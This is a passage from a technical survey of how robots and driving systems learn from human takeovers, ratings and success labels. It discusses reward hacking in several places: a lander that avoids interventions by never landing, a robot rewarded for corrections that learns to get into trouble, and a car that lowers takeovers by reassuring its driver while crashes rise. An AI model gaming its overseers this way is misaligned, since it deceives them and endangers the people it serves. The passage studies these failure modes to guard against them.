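On both tasks in *ROVE*, imitating the interventions directly often made the humanoid hesitant, and it performed worse than it had with demonstrations alone. With the staged penalty and a model that favors the better outcomes in the data, its success rate rose over three rounds from 45.0 to 80.0 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent at putting bread in a toaster.

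Drivers don't have to steer a humanoid body, but they too can be late, and sometimes they take over when the car was doing fine. Ren and colleagues tried to learn from 11,162 takeovers despite both problems. The simplest method, training the car to imitate the recorded driving, would teach it to make a mistake and then correct it late. For example, the six seconds of driving that begin three seconds before a takeover consist of three seconds of the car's mistake and three seconds of the driver's correction.

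They instead give the car alternatives to the recorded path. Five of these move the driver's correction earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The other 128 are the driving model's own 32 plans, each with three randomly altered copies. A scoring network then rates every path, given the scene. One part of its training rewards it for picking the alternative closest to what was recorded, with only a tenth of the usual weight in the six seconds before a takeover. In those six seconds it also trains on the loss

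$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,s(\tau^*) - \tilde{s}}\big),$$

where $s(\tau^*)$ is the score of the recorded path and $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average score of the alternatives. The loss shrinks as the recorded path falls below the alternatives. So the negative example is the path that the car and driver actually traced. The plans that the software proposed but never carried out get no label of their own, because nobody saw how they would have ended.

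If an alternative in the last six seconds beats the recorded path by more than 0.1, it becomes the new training target. This happened for about a third of those moments. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the parts of the driving model that propose and choose plans.

The retrained model succeeded in 81.60 percent of 587 reconstructed scenes, compared with 75.30 percent for direct imitation and 70.87 percent for the original model. That is 37 more scenes than direct imitation. The takeover loss accounts for much of this gain, since removing it lowered success from 81.39 to 77.16 percent in a slightly different set of scenes. Timing matters about as much, as success was only 75.25 percent with a single alternative that moved the correction half a second earlier.

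The scoring network is partly a judgment model, because the takeover loss trains it to identify paths that drivers in this fleet would not accept. An unnecessary takeover counts against the recorded path as much as a necessary one. But the final test measured collisions, not driver approval, so the improvement can't come only from learning what drivers approve of. The main doubt is again the simulated traffic, since a car that brakes or swerves earlier than before might well change what other road users do.

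### A model of the person who decides to step in

The labels record that someone stepped in but not why. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) proposes an explicit model of the decision to intervene. It assumes a supervisor has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, so she goes by what she expects the robot to do. In the paper's example, a robot arm moves quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to intervene if they think the robot will hit the jar, and less likely if the jar were plastic instead.

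Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, counting everything that follows from it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the supervisor's mental model of the robot, meaning the probabilities that she gives to its possible actions. If she would take action $a$ herself, she intervenes with probability

$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big] - c\Big).$$

The first two terms give the difference between the value of her own action and the value she expects from the robot's. The constant $c$ is the effort of intervening. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A rule of this form is called a probit model.

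Suppose that at the crossing, braking is worth 0, holding speed is worth $-4$, and the effort $c$ is 1. A driver who would brake herself, and who is 90 percent sure that the car will too, expects $-0.4$ from the car and takes over with probability $\Phi(0.4 - 1) \approx 0.27$. A driver in the same car on the same street who gives it only a 20 percent chance of braking expects $-3.2$ and takes over with probability $\Phi(3.2 - 1) \approx 0.99$. If holding speed were worth only $-0.5$, the distrustful driver's probability would also drop to 0.27, as with the plastic jar.

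Nobody knows $Q$ on a real robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that people are noisy experts who choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. If $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ is that probability, then

$$\ln \pi_h(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a' \mid s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'),$$

because the normalizing constant cancels. They put the left side into the probit rule in place of the difference in values, and average over the actions that the person might take. The takeover probability then depends only on what the person would do, on what she thinks the robot will do, and on $c$.

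Two networks learn these two things from the log. One is the mental model. The other is the robot's own policy, the network that chooses its actions, which also stands in for $\pi_h$ because the aim is for the robot to act as the person would. For robots with continuous movements, the joint loss is

$$J = \lambda J_1 + (1-\lambda) J_2, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

$J_1$ is large when the predicted probability of a takeover disagrees with whether one happened, and it adjusts both networks. $J_2$ is large when the policy gives low probability to the action the person took after intervening, and it adjusts only the policy.

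Moments without a takeover carry information through $J_1$. If the supervisor does nothing, her own action was probably not much better than what she expected from the robot. Other methods discard these moments or treat the robot's action in them as correct. However, her inaction is ambiguous, because training can account for it either by changing the policy or by making the mental model more trusting, and the log does not directly record what she believed.

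Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in four simulated tasks, where it matched or beat every competing method after 15 episodes. But the simulated supervisors intervened according to MILE's own rule, so these tests show how well the method works if that rule is true. A test on a real robot arm provides better evidence. The arm had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole, starting with a policy that could not do the task. After four rounds of three runs each, in which a person could take over, it succeeded 80 percent of the time, while the competing methods hardly improved.

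A study with ten participants aged 20 to 28 also tested whether the rule describes people. Participants controlled the arm about 30 to 40 percent of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than always guessing "no takeover" did, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds.

This is evidence that MILE predicts what overseers do, not that its mental model matches what they believe. Testing for that match would require participants with different beliefs about the robot, but Korkmaz and Bıyık showed everyone three runs of the same starting policy. They also list two limitations of the rule, which uses only the present situation and assumes people have an accurate picture of the robot. They discard the mental model and keep the policy when the robot goes into use.

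*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that predicts how people correct a robot rather than when. A large pretrained model proposes a movement from camera images and an instruction. A second network, the Correction Model, uses the situation and the proposal to predict how a human would change each part of the movement and how much those changes vary. In a task that involved plugging in a charger, corrections varied about three times as much for one joint of the arm as for another. The robot learns to stay closer to the predicted correction where people's corrections vary less.

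Zhao and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.2 percent across four tasks, compared with 57.5 percent for a method that used the same kind of corrections without modeling them. When they removed the robot's proposed movement from the Correction Model's input, the robot did worse on one task, hanging a snack packet on a rack, than it did with no Correction Model. A correction is a response to a particular movement, so without that movement the network can't separate the person's variability from the robot's. The Correction Model trains only on moments when someone intervened, so it can't predict whether someone will intervene.

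### When people actually intervene

MILE's rule compares actions at a single moment. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) looked at people's behavior over longer stretches in *Q-OIL*. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate network to estimate how close each situation was to success, and used it to grade both the robot and the people.

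People tended to take over when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps or had lost ground. Compared with the best one available, the robot's current action was about as good at those moments as at other times. In data it had not trained on, a rule that predicts a takeover when recent progress falls below a threshold caught 60.6 percent of the steps at which people intervened. A rule based on how bad the current action was caught 44.9 percent. Neither is a good predictor in absolute terms, since only 17.5 percent of the progress rule's alarms and 11.4 percent of the other rule's matched a human intervention.

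The finding counts against rules that consider only the current action, but less clearly against MILE, where people respond to what they expect rather than to the action itself. Someone who watches a robot stall for several seconds may come to expect little from it, so a mental model that changed with experience could reproduce the pattern. According to the study's description of its procedure, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If they had been told to do this, part of the finding reflects those instructions.

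The corrections were not very good. The researchers estimated that a correction left the robot with about 3.2 times as many steps to go as the best available action would have, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot was further from its goal at the end than at the start. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. These estimates come from a trained network, which can be wrong, but they make it hard to treat every takeover as proof that the robot made a mistake. Sometimes the person preferred another way to do the task, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot would have grasped it from the right.

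### Whether avoiding takeovers means driving well

It is tempting to train a system to avoid takeovers and leave it at that. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out when this is enough. They describe a way of behaving by $d(s,a)$, the share of time that the system spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later moments counting for less. If the overseer intervenes with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the overall rate of intervention is

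$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The possible choices of $d$ form a polytope, a many-sided solid in a space with one dimension for each situation-action pair. $\mathcal{I}$ is linear, so the behaviors with the fewest interventions make up a face of this solid. The face may be a single corner, for example when the task has one best solution and the overseer intervenes at every departure from the best action. It may also be a large flat side containing many behaviors, some of them useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer is by the largest difference in true reward between two behaviors on the face.

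If the safety driver intervenes only when the car passes close to a pedestrian at speed, the car can avoid all takeovers either by slowing down and then proceeding or by waiting at the crossing forever.

Pronovost and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated lander that an automatic supervisor stopped if it fell too fast near the ground. When trained with RLIF, a method that learns only to avoid interventions, the lander stayed away from the ground and never landed. The researchers prove that, in a limiting case, RLIF treats all behaviors without interventions as equally rewarding and favors some over others only for being more random.

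Their remedy adds a cost for departing from the policy that the system started with. The system maximizes

$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s) \,\|\, \pi_0(s)\big)$$

summed over time, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ departs from it, and $\omega$ sets how much that matters. The starting policy already knew something about landing, so the lander landed. When they began with a policy that had itself learned only from interventions, it succeeded about half the time, and their method left it there. The knowledge of what the task is had to come from somewhere other than the interventions.

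All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, and a person would probably not let the lander hover forever. If people step in when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, they will also take over from a car that waits at the crossing. The drivers in China also reacted to more than danger, and 35.8 percent of the problems in their raw logs concerned navigation. So how much we can learn about the task from a takeover depends on what overseers care about and what their employers tell them to watch for. A safety driver told only to prevent collisions would act much like the lander's supervisor.

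The training signal from a takeover can be negative or positive. RLIF gives a penalty when a person intervenes. Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus for the steps under human control, on the theory that people usually steer the robot toward promising situations even if their corrections are clumsy. But a robot that is rewarded for being corrected may learn to get into trouble. In a small grid world, the bonus did spread back to the situations before the takeover, and the simulated agent got stuck. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevented this by using one network to estimate value without the bonus and a second that adds the bonus only for the corrected step. With this setup, a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 percent of attempts, with 17 takeovers during training. A comparable method without the bonus needed 36 takeovers and never completed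 the full task.

Another problem remains even when overseers are informative. In MILE's rule, takeovers become rarer when the supervisor expects better actions from the robot, whether or not the robot has improved. The invented driver from earlier took over 95 times in 1,000 approaches and missed five crashes. If a software update made the car brake properly in 55 of the dangerous approaches, she would take over 40 times and still miss five. If the update instead only made the car dip its nose slightly, as if about to brake, and this reassured her in the same 55 approaches, she would also take over 40 times, but the car would crash 60 times.

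## Ratings and success labels: critics and value functions

A takeover shows a safety driver's judgment only at the moment she acts. Developers also want judgments of driving that nobody interrupted, and of maneuvers the car could have made but didn't. So they pay people to watch and score recordings, then train a model on the scores.

### How Waymo's raters score a path

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how this works at Waymo. They released 4,021 recordings of rare and difficult driving situations, each 20 seconds long, including one with a falling scooter and one with a flock of birds on the road. From one batch of 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic search kept 0.1 percent, and human reviewers then threw out about 70 percent of that.

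A labeler first watches the whole recording and marks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond. A forecasting network generates up to 64 paths the car could follow over the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and picks a varied shortlist, usually of fewer than 12. The rater chooses three paths from this shortlist. At least one has to be good driving, and the other two should represent different decisions, which may be worse.

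Each of the three paths starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point each for unnecessary braking and inefficiency, such as hesitating or overreacting to something far away. If a path has several faults, the rater may take off more. The best path in every scene scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

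Suppose a rater scores three paths this way for the car approaching the van at 40 km/h, starting each at 10 points. In the first, the car slows a little more than it needs to and passes with plenty of room, so the path loses 1 point and scores 9. In the second, the car stops abruptly even though the woman is still on the kerb. The path loses 1 point for braking and 1 for efficiency, so it scores 8. In the third, the car holds its speed. The path loses 2 points for safety, 2 for reaction time and 1 more for the combination, so it scores 5.

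These paths are proposals, and the car drove at most one of them. The rater sees them drawn into a replay in which the woman moves as she did on the day, whichever path the rater is considering. A rater who decides that the car would not have hit her on a given path is assuming that she would have moved the same way if the car had taken it.

### From three ratings to a score for any path

A driving model will rarely propose exactly one of the three rated paths, so Xu and colleagues need a way to extend the ratings to other paths. Their Rater Feedback Score compares the proposed path with each rated path at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. It measures the distance between them along the direction of travel, $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$, and to the side, $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$, and divides each distance by a threshold $\tau$. If the rater gave the rated path a score of $s$, the proposed path gets

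$$s \times 0.1^{\,\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right\}}.$$

A proposal inside both thresholds gets the full rating. Outside them, the score falls by a factor of ten each time the error grows by the length of another threshold. At 3 seconds the thresholds are 4 meters lengthwise and 1 meter sideways, and at 5 seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 meters. These values apply to paths that start at 11 meters per second (about 40 km/h) or faster, and they shrink to half at walking pace. At each of the two times, the formula uses the rated path that gives the highest score. It then averages the two scores and raises any average below 4 to 4.

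For example, suppose a model proposes to slow for the van in the same way as the path rated 9, but more gently. After 3 seconds it is 5 meters ahead of that path, which is 1.25 times the threshold, so it gets

$$9 \times 0.1^{0.25} \approx 5.1.$$

After 5 seconds it is 6 meters ahead, which is within the 7.2-meter threshold, so it gets the full 9. If neither of the other rated paths gives a higher score at either moment, the final score is the average, about 7.0.

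The thresholds are loose for a street with a pedestrian on it. After 3 seconds, a proposal can be up to a meter closer to the woman than the path the rater approved and still get the full 9, though a rater who saw the closer path might have called it a near miss. The minimum score of 4 also hides differences, because a proposal gets 4 whether it matches a path rated 1 or resembles none of the rated paths. In one example from Xu and colleagues, some rated paths stayed in the lane and others changed lanes. The model's path ran between them at high speed and got a 4 because it resembled none of them.

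The formula looks up three recorded ratings, on the assumption that nearby paths deserve similar ratings. It doesn't predict ratings, so it is not a judgment model.

An older and cheaper way to grade a proposed path is to measure its average distance from the path the car drove. This needs no raters, but it penalizes a model for passing an obstacle on the left when the recorded car passed on the right. Xu and colleagues plotted these distances and the rater scores for 19 entries in Waymo's public competition and found that the two measures agreed only loosely. WayNet had one of the smallest distances but one of the lower rater scores. HMVLM, described below, showed the reverse pattern.

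A later leaderboard, compiled in *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), shows more agreement at the top. The five systems with the highest rater scores are also the five closest to the recorded paths. The two measures agree less further down the list. FROST-Drive has the sixth-highest rater score, but its paths are on average 3.57 meters from the recorded ones over five seconds, the second-largest error listed. Some agreement is built in because the Rater Feedback Score is also based on distance, though to the rated paths rather than the recorded one.

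### Whether training on ratings improves driving

Once a formula turns ratings into a score for any path, developers can use the score as a reward. Xu and colleagues' comparison of three entries suggests that doing so is worthwhile. All three build on versions of the Qwen2.5 language models that also accept images. They take in camera images and the car's recent motion, then write out some reasoning and a path as text. Two of them were then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes several paths for the same scene and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

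| System | Reward in reinforcement learning | Driving datasets | Rater Feedback Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Rater Feedback Score | WOD-E2E, CoVLA | 7.986 |
| HMVLM | none | WOD-E2E | 7.736 |
| AutoVLA | closeness to the recorded path | WOD-E2E, nuPlan, nuScenes | 7.556 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the measure developers will ultimately use. That is plausible, but these three scores aren't enough to establish it, because the systems also differed in their training data, prompts, and the kinds of written reasoning they learned from. If the reward explained the ranking, rewarding closeness to the recorded path would have made AutoVLA worse than a system with no reinforcement learning, yet Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with this reward improved AutoVLA.

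Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest how much the other differences could matter. They trained a planner twice with the same data, camera network and schedule, but in the second run the network also had to reconstruct hidden parts of the image features. This extra task doesn't involve ratings, but it raised the Rater Feedback Score from 7.71 to 8.00, a gain slightly larger than the gap between Poutine and HMVLM. Changing only the random seed moved the score by about 0.05, so the top two places on the leaderboard, at 8.046 and 8.043, are effectively a tie.

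Poutine's reward presumably came from the ratings Waymo released for the 479 recordings in its validation set, since the 2,037 training recordings have no ratings and Waymo withheld the test set's ratings for the competition. The 479 recordings contain roughly 1,400 rated paths if each has one critical moment. This is a small sample, and all the ratings come from one company's raters applying that company's list of deductions.

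Poutine was also graded on new recordings with the same formula that had rewarded it. Its score is good evidence that a model can learn what satisfies the formula and apply it to new scenes. It is weaker evidence that Poutine would drive better, because no model in this benchmark controls a car, even a simulated one. A cleaner test would train one model twice, once with each reward, and compare the two versions on rater scores and on collisions and completed trips in a simulator.

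### Success labels and a robot's value function

People who label robot data often answer the simpler question of whether the robot did the job. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence built a training method on such answers and used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso.

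The method starts with the robot attempting a task many times. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator steps in to correct mistakes. Each step before the last gets a reward of −1. The last step gets 0 if the attempt was labeled a success, and a large penalty, $-C_{\text{fail}}$, if it was labeled a failure.

A second network then learns a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. It looks at the camera images and the instruction partway through an attempt and spreads its probability over 201 possible totals, and training compares this with the total that the attempt went on to earn. Before Amin and colleagues rescale it to lie between $-1$ and 0, the predicted value of situation $o_t$ amounts to

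$$V(o_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\text{steps left}] \;-\; C_{\text{fail}} \cdot P(\text{a person will label the attempt a failure}).$$

The first term predicts time, and the second predicts a person's label. The second term is usually larger when things are going badly. This value function is therefore partly a model of human judgment, although how much that matters depends on how much the labelers' opinions can affect the label.

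The value function lets the method find good and bad moments inside an attempt that has only one label. For each moment it computes the advantage, which measures whether the next 50 steps went better or worse than predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value is $-400$. Fifty steps later, the value is $-330$. The rewards for those steps sum to $-50$, so the advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$, and the robot has made slightly faster progress than expected. If the robot had instead dropped the coffee holder and the value had fallen to $-900$, the advantage would have been $-550$.

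The last stage trains the model that moves the robot. The model learns to imitate all the recorded movements, good and bad, but each is paired with a short text marking its advantage as positive or negative. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the robot's own data counts as positive. When the robot is in use, the model's input always includes the positive text, so it produces the kind of movement paired with that text in training.

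Movements by a human operator always count as positive, however the value function scores them. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded clumsy corrections, which suggests that experts often don't, though Physical Intelligence's operators may be more skilled than the participants in that study.

Compared with a version trained only on demonstrations of each task, the final model more than doubled successful attempts per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. Its success rate was above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight. Two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts each raised hourly output for T-shirts and shorts by half, so the gains did not depend on operators' corrections.

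One of the experiments shows how directly the labels shape the behavior. The robot had to fold a single orange T-shirt, and an attempt now counted as a success only if the collar was centered and facing up. The earlier model often left it facing down. People provided no corrections or new demonstrations, only success labels based on the stricter standard. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met that standard 97 percent of the time.

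Amin and colleagues used human labels both to train the robot and to measure its success. Raters judged each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers merged their answers into one success label. Relying on raters hardly matters for the boxes, because it is easy to tell whether a box was assembled and stacked within ten minutes. Deciding whether a shirt is "correctly folded" takes more judgment. Part of the improvement on laundry could therefore come from the robot learning what its raters accept, and the reported numbers don't separate that from better folding.

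A value function may not always be the best use of such data. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), from the robotics team of the Chinese company Meituan, describes a procedure called Rollback. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator takes it back to an earlier point and shows it what to do from there. The log then holds two versions of the same stretch, and training treats the robot's version as negative and the person's as positive, without estimating any values. This method succeeded 70 percent of the time at plugging in an Ethernet cable and did better than Physical Intelligence's method on the same data. But the comparison covered only one task, and the data came from a procedure designed for the winning method. The negative label is still a human judgment, because an operator decides which stretches to replace.

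### A critic that decides which rules apply

Developers can also grade driving without human raters. A common measure, EPDMS, uses recorded positions and a map to score things such as collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort, then combines the scores into one number. Its weakness is that it applies the same rules in every situation. A car that crosses the center line to get around a parked van loses points for lane keeping, although most drivers would do the same.

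NVIDIA researchers tried to fix this by letting a model of human opinion decide which rules count. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, show a vision-language model four frames of a scene, each with a camera image and an overhead drawing, and ask whether each of seven rules is useful for judging the driving there. Software then computes

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m},$$

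where $s_m$ is the score under rule $m$, $w_m$ is the rule's weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the model considers the rule useful and 0 if it doesn't. (The full version multiplies in the scores for collisions, driving direction and leaving the road, so that good scores elsewhere can't average them away.) Suppose a car passing the van gets 0.2 for lane keeping and 1 under three other rules of equal weight. With all four rules it scores 0.8, and without lane keeping it scores 1.

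The model learned from people which rules to drop. Annotators watched 10,732 segments of human driving and answered whether the driver had followed "reasonable driving practices under the current scene context". If they called the driving reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, Sun and colleagues marked that rule as irrelevant to the scene. So human judgments determine which rules apply, but the score under each rule comes from measurements. The annotators were judging human drivers, and they become overseers only when developers use the result to grade a driving system.

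A second round of training used preferences between two possible paths. The pairs came from DriveCritic, an earlier critic that compares paths but doesn't score them. GPT-4 had chosen the better path in each pair, and people had checked its choices. Sun and colleagues removed by hand the pairs with no clear winner, such as those where one car crept forward and the other stayed put. This took out about a fifth of the training pairs and a quarter of the test pairs.

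Sun and colleagues therefore call a choice a human preference when GPT-4 made it and a person accepted it. A checker may accept an answer she would not have chosen herself, so the labels may reflect some of GPT-4's taste as well as the checkers'. One result suggests this effect is not large. GPT-5, a newer model from the same company, agreed with the labels on only 55 percent of the test pairs, barely better than guessing.

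DriveJudge picked the preferred path in 82.8 percent of the test pairs, compared with 76.3 percent for DriveCritic and 70.5 percent for choosing the path closer to the recorded one. These figures exclude the pairs that were hardest to judge. Including them would probably have lowered all three.

On the other test, DriveJudge had to tell reasonable human driving from unreasonable. Given one random clip of each kind, DriveJudge scores the reasonable one higher about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for EPDMS. But the comparison is unfair to EPDMS, because Sun and colleagues built the dataset by searching for human driving that scored badly under its rules. The difference might be much smaller in ordinary traffic.

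The measured rules helped predict the verdicts. A vision-language model trained to output a score directly reached about 69 percent on the same test, while a version of DriveJudge that could use the rules reached 78 percent. People's opinions of driving depend heavily on distances and speeds, and vision-language models are poor at judging distances from images.

Sun and colleagues also used DriveJudge to grade eight existing driving models, and all of them scored higher than under EPDMS. They suggest that the rules score sensible driving too low. They may be right, but a critic that has learned to drop rules where they give low scores to acceptable driving will tend to give higher scores, so the increase alone isn't evidence that the driving models are better than people thought.

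### Labels that could be checked and labels that are only verdicts

Some labels in this section can be checked against physical evidence. If a rater records that a path hits nobody and the replay shows the car's outline overlapping a cyclist's, the rater has made a mistake. A camera could show whether the box is closed or the collar is facing up, and a clock could show whether the robot finished in time. Other labels can only be checked against another person's opinion, such as whether the car braked "too cautiously", hesitated, overreacted to something irrelevant, or drove reasonably in context.

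For labels of the first kind, it makes sense to distinguish the fact $y$ from the label $\ell$ that a person recorded. A model trained on the labels learns $p(\ell \mid x)$ for a situation $x$. If developers pay for more careful labeling, or replace the labelers with sensors, then $\ell$ gets closer to $y$ and

$$p(\ell \mid x) \to p(y \mid x),$$

which is ordinary scene prediction. The model predicted people's answers only to the extent that people made mistakes, and in principle developers can remove those. (For a path that nobody drove, $y$ also depends on how others would have reacted, so a replay settles it only if they wouldn't have reacted at all.)

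For a label such as "too cautious", there is no $y$ separate from the raters' opinions. With more careful labeling, the model's target becomes what these raters think after a thorough look, under these instructions. A scorer trained on such labels is a judgment model in the full sense, because even with perfect data it would be predicting an opinion. Waymo's Critic would be one too if any of its feedback comes from such labels.

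Such a scorer may predict the raters' opinion without representing their beliefs. We could test whether a hazard detector distinguishes the fact from the judgment, but we can't test the scorer this way because it has only the judgment to predict.

A verdict can still depend on raters' opinions even when it is defined precisely enough for a computer to check. Developers could define hesitation as standing still for more than two seconds with a clear road ahead, but somebody has to choose the two seconds. If they choose whatever value agrees best with the raters, the raters' opinion becomes part of the definition. Sun and colleagues did this when they made their training labels. To decide when a rule's score was low enough to count as a violation, they tried many thresholds and kept the ones that agreed best with the annotators, at 93.8 percent.

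If the developers choose the two seconds for some other reason, for instance because longer stops lead to more rear-end collisions, the label no longer depends on the raters. It also no longer measures what the raters meant by hesitation, which may or may not be what the developers want.

Waymo's five criteria mix fact and opinion. Whether a path hits someone is a fact about the replay, and most traffic laws are definite enough to check. When the car reacted is measurable, but whether the reaction was timely is partly opinion. Unnecessary braking and inefficiency are almost entirely opinion. The rater combines all five criteria into one score, which doesn't show which of them lowered it. A path can get 8 because it came dangerously close to a pedestrian, or because it braked for no good reason and then hesitated. A model trained only on the combined scores has to treat these two paths as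 equally good. If developers kept the criteria separate, they could train one part of the model on safety and another on caution, and check the safety part against sensor data.

Whether a model stays accurate when the raters change also depends on the kind of label. Suppose a company moves its rating work from a city where drivers edge forward into small gaps to one where they wait. Careful raters in both cities would mark the same collisions, so a model of those labels would remain accurate. But the new raters would excuse some of the braking that the old ones had marked down, so a scorer trained on the old ratings would now be wrong about those clips, even though the clips haven't changed.

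## Training the predicted world on human judgments of realism

Suppose a world model generates a video of the crossing in which the woman steps off the kerb, the car holds its speed, and the corner of the bumper passes through her. A rater calls the video unrealistic. Developers can use that rating to change what the model predicts will happen in the street. The raters in the previous section judged driving rather than predictions, and their scores trained a separate critic or value function.

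Wang and colleagues collected judgments of this kind only to evaluate ReactDrive.

### Turning comparisons into transition probabilities

The most direct way to do this is Dynamics Learning from Human Feedback (DLHF), which Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose for correcting a world model when new recordings would be expensive or dangerous to collect. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as Lang and colleagues' formula for a person comparing two recordings. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the scores of two runs, a person prefers $A$ with probability

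$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the S-shaped function. Developers normally fit $R$ to people's choices and use it as a reward. DLHF replaces $R$ with the log-probability that the world model gives to the run,

$$\ell_\theta(A) = \sum_t \ln p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the world model's parameters. There is no separate reward network. The formula now assumes that people prefer the run that the world model considers more probable, and training adjusts the world model until that is true.

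If a rater preferred $A$, the loss is $-\ln \sigma(\ell_\theta(A) - \ell_\theta(B))$. Training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it fastest, which is

$$\big(1 - P_\theta(A \succ B)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(A) - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(B)\big).$$

This makes the transitions in the preferred run more likely and those in the rejected run less likely. The factor in front makes the change larger when the model assigned a lower probability to the rater's choice.

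The question raters answer strongly affects what the model learns. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two runs through a maze with the same start and goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, and the other takes three because it passes through a wall. A rater asked which run is better at the task may choose the shortcut, and training on that answer would make the model more likely to predict that walls are passable. The same rater may reject the shortcut if asked which run is more realistic.

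### What a comparison leaves open

A comparison contains much less information than a recorded transition. When each run is a single step, as in all of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' experiments, the formula reduces to

$$P_\theta(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

Suppose an agent in the maze walks into a wall, and the model gives probability 0.2 to staying put, 0.6 to passing through and 0.2 to landing two cells away. A rater prefers staying put to passing through. The loss falls almost to zero once staying put is 100 times as likely as passing through, even if the model now gives nearly all its probability to landing two cells away. Training on a recording of the agent staying put would penalize probability on either wrong outcome. The preferred run can also be wrong, if both predictions were bad and the rater chose the less absurd one.

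Bhamidipaty and colleagues estimate that it takes around 1 million preference labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. They trained small world models from scratch on four puzzle games and compared the two kinds of training at those sizes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, the errors were close, at 0.018 with preferences and 0.020 with recordings. On a sliding-tile puzzle, the preference labels did far better, with an error of 0.01 against 0.66. The estimate is therefore rough, and the researchers did not try to find the number of labels at which the two methods give equal error.

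RENEW is designed to get more improvement from each label. It trains three copies of the world model and looks for situations in which their predictions disagree, which usually means that the original data covered those situations poorly. It then requests more comparisons in those situations, retrains, and repeats. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions that the models predicted correctly after 1,600 labels. The models started from copies that were each trained on 500 recorded transitions.

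| Maze size | Before preferences | Labels spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Correcting an existing model therefore takes far fewer labels than building one. Choosing which comparisons to label also seems to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. In Sokoban, 100,000 evenly spread labels made the pretrained model slightly worse, while RENEW improved it. But evenly spread labels did better on two simple continuous-motion control tasks when each query compared two candidates.

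None of these experiments used human labelers, whether the models learned from scratch or started from recordings. A program labeled each pair by checking which prediction was closer to the true next state, so the labels gave accurate but partial information about that state. The results therefore show only that a world model can learn facts from comparisons, not what happens when the comparisons reflect people's opinions.

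Human judgments would at least add noise. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judging generated videos agreed 77 percent of the time when they gave each video a pass or a fail, but only 55 percent of the time when they compared two videos. DLHF relies on comparisons, and two samples from the same world model in the same situation will often look much alike.

### Human scores for generated driving video

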